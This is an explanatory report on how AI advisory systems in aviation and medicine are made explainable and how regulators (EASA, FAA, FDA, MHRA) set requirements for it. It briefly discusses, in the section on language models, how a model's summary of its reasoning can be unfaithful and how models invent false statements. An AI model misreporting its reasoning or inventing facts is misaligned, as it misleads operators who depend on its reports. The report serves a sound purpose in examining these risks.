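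Conformal prediction replaces the single figure with a set of plausible answers that has a guaranteed error rate. Suppose a model predicts how many seconds remain until an aircraft lands, and the designer wants the displayed range to contain the true time at least 90% of the time. The developers run the model on 99 past flights not used in its training, sort its errors by size, and take the 90th smallest, say 40 seconds. A prediction of 300 seconds is then displayed as "260 to 340 seconds". In general, with n past cases and a permitted error rate α, they take the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

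The same method works for choices, such as which airport to use. The error score for each past case might be 1 minus the probability the model gave to the airport that experts chose. If the cutoff from past cases is 0.75, the display shows every airport with a probability of at least 0.25. If three airports have probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, it shows the first two. The crew can see from a longer list that the model cannot narrow the choice, but not why.

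The guarantee holds for any model, even a network with a billion weights, but only if new cases statistically resemble the past ones. It is also an average over all cases. If one flight in ten meets a storm, a system could be right 93% of the time in fair weather and only 63% in storms and still reach 90% overall (0.9 × 0.93 + 0.1 × 0.63). A crew in a storm would see the same 90% as every other crew. It is also harder to define a right answer for some tasks than for others. A predicted landing time can be checked against the actual time, but for the best diversion airport there may be only the opinion of the experts who labeled the past cases.

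A range warning alerts the operator when a new case does not resemble the tested ones. The simplest version stores the lowest and highest value of each input during testing and gives a warning when a value falls outside them. This misses unusual combinations. If testing included strong crosswinds and icy runways but never both together, a case with both would still pass the check. More careful methods measure how far the whole case lies from the tested cases, but someone has to choose the distance that triggers a warning. Under either method, the advice may still be right when a warning appears, but testing does not support it.

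EASA's concept paper includes objectives on confidence and input monitoring. Kirwan also argues that operators need to know more than whether a system is on, including how confident it is given its training data. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) reached a related conclusion in a four-year project whose products included an assistant to help pilots choose alternate airports. According to DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026), trust depends on more than performance, and clear information about what a system can and cannot do is crucial.

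### Sentences filled in by fixed rules

Software can also write explanations from templates, which are sentences with blanks for names and numbers. A rule selects the template that fits the event, and the program fills in the blanks. The Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), which proposes the order in which aircraft should use the runway, writes explanations this way for controllers at Alicante airport in Spain. ISA is one of six prototypes from HAIKU, a European research project on AI assistants for aviation that also produced COMBI. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) describes how ISA works.

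Tower controllers usually work out the sequence in their heads, combining flight data with their experience of how long aircraft take to taxi and land. ISA calculates it in two steps, starting with a learned model that estimates how many seconds remain until each arriving aircraft lands. The model uses XGBoost, software that builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. Kirwan describes ISA as based on a neural network, but Venditti and colleagues describe its components in more detail.

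In the second step, an optimizer looks for the sequence in which the last flight finishes with the runway as early as possible. It takes into account the estimated arrival times, the time each departure needs for pushback and taxiing, the required gap between flights, and constraints that Alicante's controllers supplied. The method, mixed integer linear programming, handles problems that combine yes-or-no choices, such as which aircraft goes first, with quantities such as times. In simplified form, let tᵢ be the time when aircraft i uses the runway, eᵢ the earliest time it could do so, and sᵢⱼ the gap needed if j follows i. The optimizer then minimizes T subject to

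T ≥ tᵢ and tᵢ ≥ eᵢ for every aircraft i, and tⱼ ≥ tᵢ + sᵢⱼ whenever i goes before j.

For an arriving aircraft, the learned model estimates eᵢ, so any error in that estimate becomes part of the problem the optimizer solves.

Rules then turn the result into text. When a controller hovers over an aircraft's place in the sequence, ISA shows "Expected time to use the runway: XX:XX". The designers considered several alternatives and chose the simplest. If the first two aircraft swap places, the text for the new first aircraft adds "Z' before Callsign_B", meaning Z minutes ahead of the second, and the text for the second adds "New #1: Callsign_A". The consistent wording helps controllers find the information quickly.

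#### Four levels of detail

Controllers can ask for more detail when they have time. HAIKU based this arrangement on construal level theory, which the psychologists Trope and Liberman set out in 2003. According to this theory, people think about distant things in general terms and near things in concrete detail. Things can be distant in time, in space or socially, or because they seem unlikely. In 2022 McDermott and Folds used the theory to arrange information for military command systems in six levels, each with an estimated reading time. ISA's designers adapted the scheme, shortened the times and removed levels that controllers found unnecessary.

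| Level | McDermott and Folds | ISA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Main claim and key indicators (about 10 seconds) | Overview of expected arrivals and departures (under 5 seconds) |
| 2 | Adds the main causes (about 30 seconds) | Adds the immediate solution for a sequence change (under 10 seconds) |
| 3 | Adds the most important paths in the full causal model (about 5 minutes) | Adds the complete data leading to the change (under 1 minute) |
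| 4 | Adds the full measurement model (about 30 minutes) | Adds a log of all changes in the session, for use afterwards (1 to 5 minutes) |
| 5 | Adds the history of all measurements (about 60 minutes) | None |
| 6 | Adds all anomalies and alternatives considered (over 60 minutes) | None |

ISA's times are design targets, and Venditti and colleagues report no measurements of how long controllers took to read each level. The researchers expect controllers to rely on level 2 at busy times and to open level 3 when traffic is calmer. Level 4 is for supervisors, training and briefing the next shift. ISA has no counterpart to the sixth level of the older scheme, so a controller cannot look up which sequences the optimizer rejected or how much worse they were.

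Construal level theory supports having several levels of detail better than it supports the choice of when to use each one. The theory predicts that people think in detail about things that are near, such as an aircraft three minutes from landing. But ISA's designers expect controllers to want the brief version at such moments because time is short, which has little to do with psychological distance.

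#### The unexplained estimate

None of the four levels, as Venditti and colleagues describe them, explains how the learned model arrived at its estimated landing time. Level 3 comes closest, because it shows the steps that led to a change in the sequence and the data behind them. A controller may therefore be able to compare the estimate with the aircraft's speed, but not see how much weight the model gave that speed.

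Even the optimizer's part gets little explanation at level 2. The designers intend this level to give the main reason for a change, but their sample wording gives only a time and the aircraft that swapped places. The time is a result of the optimization, not a cause of the new order, so the text is closer to a bare output than to a partial explanation. Kirwan's example from the same system is more informative because it gives a cause that a controller can check on the radar. An arriving British Airways flight is faster than expected, so the gap before it is now too short for a KLM departure, and the arrival moves ahead.

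The order of the two flights depends on the predicted landing time. Suppose the KLM flight needs 150 seconds to take off and leave a safe gap, and the model predicts that the British Airways flight will land in 180 seconds. The KLM flight goes first. If the prediction drops to 120 seconds, the British Airways flight goes first. This change is correct if the British Airways flight has sped up and wrong if the model is off by 60 seconds, but ISA's text would be the same in both cases.

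The omission looks more like a design choice than a necessity. Because XGBoost builds decision trees, a program can quickly calculate exact Shapley weights for each estimate, and a template could turn them into "40 seconds earlier than usual, mainly because of speed". Conformal prediction could add a range of plausible landing times and show when it is unclear which of two aircraft will land first. Both would point to the part of the system most likely to be wrong, though neither would give the full reasoning, since few people could follow the sum of many trees. In ISA's favor, controllers can check each estimate within minutes, when the aircraft lands, so they can learn from experience how far to trust the system.

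Controllers may not have long to object, however. Kirwan reports that if the controller does nothing, ISA puts the change into effect after a short period. ISA is therefore somewhere between decision support and automation. A level 3 explanation takes up to a minute to read, so the change could take effect before the controller has finished reading. Controllers told the project that they would probably use ISA when their workload was high, which is also when they would have the least time to read.

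Evidence on how well the explanations work comes from early in the project. HAIKU had tested them for the tower assistant by February 2024, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, a summary in CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. Venditti and colleagues say the early sessions used low-fidelity prototypes and that a final session would test a realistic one. The project ended in August 2025 (TRIMIS, *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*), and its listed deliverables include a second validation report covering all six prototypes (CORDIS, *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*). The papers by Kirwan and by Venditti and colleagues give no results from that report, so they establish that controllers helped shape ISA's explanations, but not that the explanations improve decisions.

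### Reasons and citations written by a language model

Templates cover only the events their designers foresaw. A large language model can write about any event and answer follow-up questions, but it can also hallucinate, which means inventing plausible but false statements. Kirwan leaves such models out of the assistants he considers, partly for this reason.

A language model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. If the model names an airport first and gives its reasons afterwards, the written reasons cannot have influenced the choice. Reasons written first can influence the choice, but may not. Many current models write a long passage of working before they answer, and the operator sees only a summary of it. The summary can be unfaithful by misreporting the working, or by accurately reporting working that did not determine the answer.

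Citations let the operator check a summary against its sources. Usually, the developers divide the manuals and reports into short passages and use a model to convert each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The program converts each question in the same way and finds the closest passages. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors, a · b / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The program then gives the language model the best matches, the question and any live data, and instructs it to cite the passages it uses.

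Citations do not show which passages the search missed. If the relevant warning uses different words from the question, it may rank eleventh when the program retrieves only ten passages, and the user will have no sign that it is missing. The cited page may also fail to support the sentence attached to it. Software can catch some of these errors by checking every number and quotation against the source. This check would catch an invented runway length, but it would not show whether a correct length played any part in the advice.

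Aviation companies are now trying out language models, mostly away from the flight deck. Lufthansa Group investigated a troubleshooting assistant built on one, under an innovation partnership with EASA, the European regulator. EASA included the results in the program of its August 2025 AI conference (EASA, 2025). Cited sources are more promising for troubleshooting than for an urgent diversion, because someone troubleshooting a fault often has time to open the manual and read the page.

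In May 2026 Airbus signed an agreement with the French developer Mistral AI. Airbus (2026) lists possible uses that include producing technical documents, supporting engineers during development and certification, and automatically recognizing objects from aboard an aircraft. Some of this work has begun. Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* (2026) names help for pilots as another target. The announcement does not mention how these systems would explain their output, and one method will not suit them all. An engineer can check a draft document against the sources it cites, but a pilot whose display identifies an object ahead would need to see the part of the camera image that led to the identification, or a similar earlier image.

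## What aviation regulators require to be explained, and to whom

An authority normally has to approve the system before a company can show any of these summaries to a flight crew. In Europe, the main guidance on what to explain is Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. EASA wrote this non-binding paper to show companies what to expect while it prepares formal rules, and it may also refer to the paper in individual certification projects.

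The paper consists largely of numbered objectives, each stating what the applicant (the company seeking approval) should do. Many objectives have an "anticipated means of compliance", which describes how an applicant could meet them. The objectives on explanation are numbered EXP-01 to EXP-19.

### One definition, two audiences

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an AI application produces its results. The information should have "the appropriate level of detail" and come at the appropriate time. The definition does not require a complete account, and the appropriate detail and timing depend on who is asking.

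The objectives therefore come in two sets. EXP-01 to EXP-09 concern engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators, and belong to the part of the paper on checking the model. EXP-10 to EXP-19 concern end users and belong to the part on human factors, which deals with how people perceive, understand and operate equipment.

For the technical audience, the applicant should list everyone who needs explanations (EXP-01) and what each of them needs (EXP-02). At a minimum, the explanations should clarify how outputs depend on inputs, help detect remaining bias and help show that the model has no unintended behaviors. Under EXP-03, the applicant should choose methods that explain the model as a whole, single outputs, or both. EASA's examples come from image-recognition networks. To learn about the model as a whole, engineers can generate the picture that most strongly activates part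 of the network. To explain a single output, they can produce a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the input picture that most influenced it. Such a map might have shown that the triangular outline of a traffic cone led to Daedalean's false helicopter detection.

These explanations depend on learning assurance. The applicant first defines the operational design domain, meaning the conditions the model has to handle. For a model that predicts landing times, these might include aircraft types, wind speeds and amounts of traffic. The applicant then shows that the data are correct and represent those conditions, trains the model on some of the data, and tests it on data not used in training. The tests should show that the model generalizes, meaning it performs well on new cases, and that it is robust, meaning it keeps performing well in all foreseeable conditions. Engineers also have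 to verify the version of the model that will run in the aircraft or control center.

EASA considers explanation impractical without this evidence. But it acknowledges that learning assurance may not reveal enough about the inner design of a complex model, such as a neural network. It aims to open the black box "as much as practicable" and to deal with the remaining risk by other means. EASA thus accepts that even developers and certifiers may be able to get only a partial explanation.

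### The AI levels and the explanation expected at each

How much an end user needs to know depends partly on how the work is divided between the user and the AI. EASA distinguishes three levels of AI, each with two sublevels.

| Level | What the system does | End user's authority | Explanation expected during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | Helps gather and analyze information | Full | No more than for existing systems |
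| 1B: assistance | Helps the end user choose what to do | Full | Enough to support the decision |
| 2A: cooperation | Acts automatically under the end user's direction | Full | Enough to work with the system, weighed against the effort of taking it in |
| 2B: collaboration | Makes some decisions and acts on them under supervision | Partial | Enough to negotiate and pursue a shared goal, weighed against the same effort |
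| 3A: safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, with a person who can override it after an alert | Limited | Enough to override it when necessary |
| 3B: unsupervised automation | Decides and acts with no end user | None | None |

The need for specific guidance on explanation begins at EASA's Level 1B, which covers systems that help to choose between options, even if they show only some of the options. Systems that only organize information are at Level 1A. One of EASA's examples of Level 1B is a cockpit assistant that suggests the best diversion. A learned system that recommended three nearby airports would also be at Level 1B, but one that only sorted the nearby airports would be at Level 1A.

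This boundary leaves a gap because Level 1A also includes predictions. If a neural network predicts that the fog at the destination will clear by 15:00, that forecast could determine where the crew lands just as a recommendation could. Yet EASA expects no explanation beyond what existing rules require. Those rules include a detailed standard for flight deck design in large aircraft, but EASA found no requirement to consider human factors in the design of air traffic control equipment, so a controller would have less protection than a pilot.

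The levels apply only to systems that contain a learned model, so the ordinary rules for software would probably apply instead to the readable diversion software that Zhang and colleagues tested.

ISA, the runway assistant at Alicante airport, is harder to classify. Because it carries out a change unless the controller objects, it looks more like Level 2A than Level 1B. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt. It also tells them to classify a system by the most it can do, so the level does not change from one phase of a flight to the next.

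At Level 3B, nobody is present to read an explanation during operation. Engineers, authorities and investigators still need explanations at every level, and EASA expects the amount of detail they need to depend mainly on how much harm a failure could do.

### The ten objectives for end users

The table below paraphrases EASA's objectives for operational explainability. The examples in the last column do not come from EASA.

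| Objective | What the applicant should do | Example for a diversion display |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Determine what explanation each relevant output needs | Consider the recommended airport and the fuel forecast separately |
| EXP-11 | Present explanations clearly and unambiguously | "Runway 600 m longer than needed" instead of "runway OK" |
| EXP-12 | Make explanations relevant to judging the decision or action | Include facts that could reveal a bad choice |
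| EXP-13 | Set the level of abstraction | One line in an emergency, more in a quiet cruise |
| EXP-14 | Let end users adjust that level, if the system can be customized | A setting for brief or detailed reasons |
| EXP-15 | Define when explanations are available | Reasons appear together with the recommendation |
| EXP-16 | Provide explanations or further details on request | A tap opens the comparison with other airports |
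| EXP-17 | Ensure that explanations are valid | No false or invented reasons |
| EXP-18 | Train end users to handle warnings about operating range and confidence | A procedure for conditions outside the tested range |
| EXP-19 | Inform end users of unsafe operating conditions in time to act | A warning before the crew relies on the advice |

#### Relevance and the cost of detail

Under EXP-12, an explanation is relevant only if the person who receives it can use it to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate. An explanation that lists three advantages of an airport but omits a fact that rules it out would fail this test, however clear it was.

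EASA suggests, as means of compliance, six kinds of information that an explanation might include. For a diversion, the first two could be the goal (landing with a set amount of fuel left) and the conditions assumed in training (for example, only flights in Europe). The third is the system's reasoning, either as its logic or as the steps it took and the weight it gave each factor. The last three are the circumstances it considered, any trade-off it made between safety, operations and cost, and the sources of its data. The sources matter because two pilots who rely on different weather data may disagree without knowing why.

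A display that provided all of this would come close to showing the full reasoning, if people could follow it. EASA presents the list as a set of possibilities, so leaving out an item does not by itself violate EXP-12. The weights would also need to be defined carefully, because the same airport can have quite different Shapley weights depending on the baseline, and EASA does not specify one.

EXP-13, by contrast, gives a reason to limit detail. A detailed explanation may give the end user the best understanding, but it also takes effort to absorb, which EASA calls its "cognitive cost", and may slow the crew down in a critical situation. If the explanation is very short, the crew may not understand the advice. EASA therefore describes a trade-off between detail and cognitive cost as essential.

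Three circumstances affect how detailed an explanation should be. Experienced end users may need less detail than novices. People in urgent situations need concise explanations, while those with a low workload can receive more detailed ones. Users who trust the system may accept less detail than those who doubt it, but trust is the most questionable of the three because it can be misplaced.

Under EXP-14, the designer can set a default level of detail, the end user can choose one beforehand, or the system can adapt it to the situation within limits fixed in the design. If the system adapts it, the same recommendation might come with five facts during a quiet cruise and two after an engine failure. The crew would then have to learn that a shorter explanation does not mean the system used fewer facts.

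#### Timing

Some of the explanation can come before the flight. EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for what end users learn about a system in training and later use to interpret its behavior. A captain who knows that the software generally gives more weight to a long runway than to a short flight can often guess why it selected a distant airport.

During operation, information should come before a decision or action that affects how the operation proceeds. In EASA's example, the crew needs to know before a system lowers the landing gear, because the lowered gear changes the aircraft's performance. Other explanations can come afterwards, for instance when the end user asks for them then. They can also come afterwards in time-critical situations, where EASA sees "no need or benefit" in a real-time explanation.

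This goes further than EXP-13, under which explanations in urgent situations should be concise but still given. The two statements fit together best if the second concerns actions that the system takes itself. If an automatic system has already started a climb to avoid another aircraft, the pilot can read the reasons later. But at Level 1B the system only recommends, and the pilot has to judge the advice before acting. A later explanation could not help with that and would defeat the purpose of EXP-12. EASA does not draw this distinction or state how many seconds make a situation time-critical.

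Together, the objectives allow the applicant to spread an explanation over time. Crews could learn the system's usual reasoning in training, see a few facts beside the recommendation, and open the rest on request. A one-line diversion display could therefore satisfy EASA if it contained the right facts and more detail was available. If the system can only be partly explained, a request under EXP-16 may produce only a longer summary.

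#### Validity without a method

EXP-17 is a single sentence requiring the applicant to ensure that the explanation of each relevant output is valid. It has no means of compliance. EXP-10, EXP-18 and EXP-19 have none either, but an assessor can check those fairly easily by looking for an analysis, a training procedure or a warning.

Validity is harder to check, partly because the objective does not clearly define it. "Long runway" could count as valid because the runway is long, or only if its length influenced the recommendation. A company could prove the first with an airport chart, but to prove the second it would have to test the explanation against the model. For an opaque model, that would require a method that EASA has not supplied. The definition of explainability calls for "reliable" information, which supports the stricter reading but gives no way to test for it.

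### Confidence, monitoring and records

An explanation can be clear and relevant even when the model is working in conditions it can't handle. EASA therefore wants systems to check their operating conditions. Under EXP-04, a system should be able to indicate the level of confidence in its output, based on measurements or on an estimate of its uncertainty. Uncalibrated scores would be weak evidence of that confidence.

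EXP-05 to EXP-07 require monitoring of three things:

- **Inputs.** They should stay within the operational design domain in both range and distribution. A simple check of the lowest and highest tested values would therefore not be enough.
- **Outputs.** They should stay within the specified limits of performance. A predicted landing time that no aircraft could achieve might be one sign of trouble.
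- **Confidence.** It should stay within the specified level. If the minimum is 80% and the system has only 65% confidence in an airport, the monitor should detect this.

The system should record the monitoring results (EXP-08). These can also reach the end user, since EASA says that explanations should include the level of confidence "as needed". EXP-18 and EXP-19 bring this monitoring into the cockpit or control room through training and timely warnings. A warning does not explain why the system chose an airport, but it may be more useful than that explanation if current conditions are unlike any in the model's training data.

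EXP-09 covers recording data for later use. The airline or air traffic control provider needs the data to monitor whether people are using the system safely. The manufacturer needs it to check whether real conditions are drifting from those it assumed in training. After an accident, safety investigators need enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and to identify when communication between the system and the end user broke down. This may require voice recordings or images of the workstation. Aircraft should store the data in crash-resistant memory that can retain it for long periods without power.

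These records contain the model's inputs and outputs but not its reasons, though they still help considerably. Issue 02 covers only models that stay fixed after approval, so investigators could enter the recorded inputs into the same model, reproduce its advice, and change one input at a time to see which ones affected it. For a large neural network, this would give them a much better summary of the model's reasoning than the crew had, but not the full reasoning.

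### The initial limit on criticality

For aircraft, assurance level A is for failures that could be catastrophic, level B for hazardous ones, level C for major ones and level D for minor ones. Air traffic control uses its own scales, where 1 is the most critical.

For supervised learning, EASA will initially accept learned components in aircraft only at level C or below, and in air traffic control it excludes software assurance levels 1 and 2. The limit is stricter for unsupervised learning, in which a model looks for patterns in data without being given correct answers, and components in aircraft can only be at level D. EASA says it set these limits because it has little operational experience with its guidance and because methods for meeting some objectives at the highest levels do not yet exist.

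The limits depend on the possible harm, regardless of how explainable the model is. A small decision tree learned from data would be subject to the same limit as a network with a billion weights if both could cause the same harm, even though an engineer could read the tree in a minute.

Explanation can still affect the assurance level indirectly. Suppose a manufacturer argues that recommending the wrong airport would have only minor effects because the crew would catch the mistake. The low assurance level then depends on the crew having the information and time to catch it, so a display that hid the decisive fact would undermine the argument for certification.

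### How the AI Act reaches aviation

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, sets requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III, Section 2, including transparency and human oversight. These requirements mostly do not apply directly to aviation. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation safety law, so that the European Commission must take them into account when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI systems that serve as safety components. EASA prepares those rules, so the detailed obligations for a cockpit display will come from aviation law.

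Under EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742*, the agency is to propose a general framework, develop ways of complying with it, adapt the rules for the areas of aviation named in Article 108, and then do the same for other areas, such as airports. The work builds on Issue 02 and may change 17 regulations or sets of regulations, from airworthiness to controller licensing. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* links the agency's ethics objectives to the AI Act's articles on risk management, data, transparency and human oversight.

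EASA published the first result, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on November 10, 2025, and describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency says that operational explainability is key to ensuring that operators understand a system's limitations and can intervene safely. This is a narrower purpose than understanding each recommendation. The proposal also keeps an initial limit on criticality and prevents safety-related systems from learning in service.

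These proposals are not yet law. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), EASA planned to publish the second proposal in 2026. In September, Ryan reported that EASA had not yet published it or responded to the comments on the first.

On June 3, 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper and accepted comments until August 12. EASA (2026) says that this version adds Level 3 and two more kinds of AI: reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicit knowledge.

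According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the opening chapters of EASA's Issue 03 keep the distinction between explanations for end users and those for developers, certifiers and investigators. These chapters reportedly also add a Level 0 for systems that have no direct contact with an end user, and include large language models under strict limits on criticality. The lack of a method for EXP-17 matters more when language models are included, because the reasons these models write may be only justifications.

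The post also mentions two proposed changes that could affect how much depends on explanation. A system that makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual, except where failure would be most catastrophic. Issue 02 ruled out such reductions for items within learned components. For oversight at Level 3, EASA proposes that either a person intervenes when the system gives an alert or an independent technical system takes over the person's monitoring role. A person who joins only after an alert will not have been following events, so the first explanation they receive would have to describe the situation as well as the system's reasons.

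### The FAA and the joint industry standard

According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, conventional methods of assuring safety assume that a designer can explain every aspect of a system, and this assumption does not carry over easily to AI. The agency is therefore developing new ways to show that AI systems are safe, starting with lower-risk uses. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt, because they need different methods. The designer remains responsible for the system in either case.

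The FAA prefers to apply its existing human factors rules to problems between people and automation, unless AI creates risks that other automation might not. It is debatable whether opaque advice is such a risk, since a pilot may not know the inner workings of a conventional autopilot either, although its engineers do. EASA considers new guidance necessary as soon as a learned system supports a decision.

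The two agencies also differ over whether a system should explain itself through dialogue with the pilot. EASA's example of Level 2B is a virtual copilot that works with the pilot toward a shared goal, and the agency wants such a system to present arguments and respond to the pilot's. The FAA says that AI can perform autopilot functions but "cannot be a copilot", and warns that pilots must not mistake a system for a person they can reason or negotiate with. In the agency's view, pilots need a solid understanding of the automation's modes, normal operation and malfunctions. EASA shares some of the concern about treating systems as people, and uses the term "situation representation" for what a system computes about its surroundings because "situation awareness" would suggest a human mind.

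EUROCAE, a European body that develops aviation standards, and SAE International, a US-based engineering organization, are writing an industry standard for both sides of the Atlantic through a joint committee they set up in 2019. The draft is called both ED-324 and ARP6983. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation of the seventh draft, the first edition concentrates on learning assurance for supervised models that do not change in service.

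For aircraft, the draft has the same upper limit as Issue 02, level C, but for air traffic control it allows software assurance level 2, which EASA initially excludes. This was the position in August 2025, when the committee was still dealing with about 1,800 comments from an earlier vote, so the limit may have changed.

The first edition of ED-324 leaves out human factors, so a manufacturer could follow the whole standard and still have no guidance on what to tell a pilot. The committee has a separate group for this subject, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists the group's report as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026. The committee's target for the standard itself was June 2026, but EUROCAE (2026) still listed it as in development, and *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) gives December as the new target.

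### Permission for short explanations

Issue 02 permits partial explanations but does not generally prefer them. It supports brevity most strongly in urgent situations, where EASA expects concise explanations and sometimes none until later. When there is time, EASA allows more detail, and EXP-16 lets end users ask for it. An applicant could not cite Issue 02 to justify withholding the comparison of airports from a captain who wanted it and had time to read it.

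EASA's recent wording is just as neutral. In a September 2026 presentation to the heads of aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific, the agency said that the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context" (EASA, 2026). This could justify one line in an emergency or several pages in a maintenance hangar. The agency also suggests that authorities ask applicants how they have handled explanations, and whether the role they expect a person to play is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. The second question matters for any short explanation, because an applicant may wrongly assume that the crew will be free to ask for more detail.

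The FAA relies on existing human factors rules, which do not favor partial explanations. The joint standard does not address explanations for operators.

The sharper disagreement is over explanations that are partial because the model is opaque. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. That position would allow a short display backed by a fuller account, but not an opaque model for which only a summary is available. Issue 02 would allow both, provided that the applicant stays within the limit on criticality and addresses the remaining risk.

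## What medicine, nuclear power and general European law require

In aviation, a crew in a hurry can expect a shorter explanation, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, assumes that a doctor in a hurry cannot review the software's advice at all.

### The US test for clinical decision support

In December 2016, Congress removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Software outside the definition does not need the FDA's permission before sale. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, list four conditions, all of which the software has to meet:

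1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports health care professionals or gives them recommendations.
4. It enables them to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

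The first condition excludes many opaque models. Under it, a neural network that analyses scans or heart traces is a device, however well its output is explained. The fourth condition therefore matters mainly for software that works from patients' records, though such software may also contain an opaque model.

The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), is not binding. It interprets the third condition as allowing a ranked list of treatments but not a single specific directive. When only one option is clinically appropriate, however, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends just that option, provided the software meets the other conditions.

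To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that manufacturers provide four kinds of information:

- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients
- the medical information it needs, with instructions for obtaining it and standards for its quality
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies
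- relevant facts about the individual patient, including anything missing or unexpected in the record

One of the agency's examples is software that recommends an antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The software might show those three facts, warn that the record contains no allergy information, and link to the treatment guideline so that a doctor can check the recommendation against it.

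The FDA expects this information however complex the software is, even if the algorithm is secret. It does not ask for the full reasoning, and it advises manufacturers to avoid information overload, put the facts most important to the decision first, and make further detail available as appropriate. EASA's objectives for end users are similar.

A manufacturer could supply almost everything on the list for an opaque model. The general method can be described as broadly as "machine learning", and the guidance says only that seeing how the logic was applied to the patient "will aid" understanding. The law says a clinician must be able to review the basis of a recommendation, and it is less clear that this information reveals it. Suppose a neural network recommends a drug, and the display lists 12 facts about the patient and the results of clinical studies. The doctor can judge whether the drug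 suits the patient, but cannot tell whether the network recommended it because of the patient's kidney function or an accidental pattern in the training data. This appears to be acceptable under the guidance, provided that the doctor relies on their own judgment of the drug.

### Urgent medical decisions

In the FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the advice. Such software is still allowed, but the agency oversees it as a medical device. The guidance illustrates the boundary with pairs of similar products.

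| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA regulates the software as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

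Alarms for stroke and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are also devices.

The first pair shows that the boundary depends on more than reading time. A doctor could read a long explanation in 24 hours, but a patient who may have a heart attack within that time could need treatment in minutes. The FDA sets no general threshold, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

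The 2022 version of the guidance treated urgency under the third condition, as a question of whether the software merely supports a decision. The 2026 version moves it to the fourth. Covington considers the overall approach unchanged, but the move makes it clearer why urgency matters, since an explanation offers little protection if the clinician has no time to use it.

The FDA also bases its position on automation bias, the tendency to depend too much on an automated system's suggestions. It can lead a clinician to follow bad advice, or to miss a problem because the software gave no warning. The FDA says the bias grows in urgent situations, when people cannot adequately consider other information, but the only source it cites for this is a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference. That is weak evidence for a claim about clinicians today, but the basic argument holds without it, because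 even an unbiased doctor with 30 seconds cannot review an explanation that takes two minutes to read.

EASA's preference for concise explanations in emergencies does not directly contradict the FDA's position. The FDA is deciding whether software can avoid its oversight because a clinician will check the advice, while EASA is deciding what a system should show its users when an authority will examine that system anyway. A manufacturer could satisfy both agencies by having a system for urgent use approved and giving it a short explanation.

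The FDA's reasoning weakens the argument that an aircraft system can have a lower assurance level because the crew would catch its mistakes. That argument assumes the crew can independently review the system's output under time pressure, which the FDA treats as unlikely. The manufacturer would therefore need evidence that crews can do this in the time available.

### British medical guidance

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the United Kingdom, makes a distinction similar to the American one. Under its guidance on software and apps, decision support may fall outside the device rules if it only provides reference information to a professional who ultimately relies on their own knowledge. Software that interprets data may be a device if the professional does not review the raw data. The standard therefore concerns whether the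 professional checks the patient's data rather than the software's reasons. A doctor can meet it with an opaque model by reading the test results, but this may take longer than reading a summary.

In 2021 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that developers should consider how well people can interpret the model's output, and focus on how well the person and the model perform together. Another is that they should give users clear information on the device's intended use, its performance for different groups of patients, its training and test data, and its known limitations.

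The same three regulators added principles on transparency in 2024. These cover a device's intended use, development and performance and, "when available", its logic. That qualification allows for models whose logic nobody has been able to extract. The principles also encourage developers to suit the information and its timing to the user's needs. They are recommendations, so they do not create a separate legal test.

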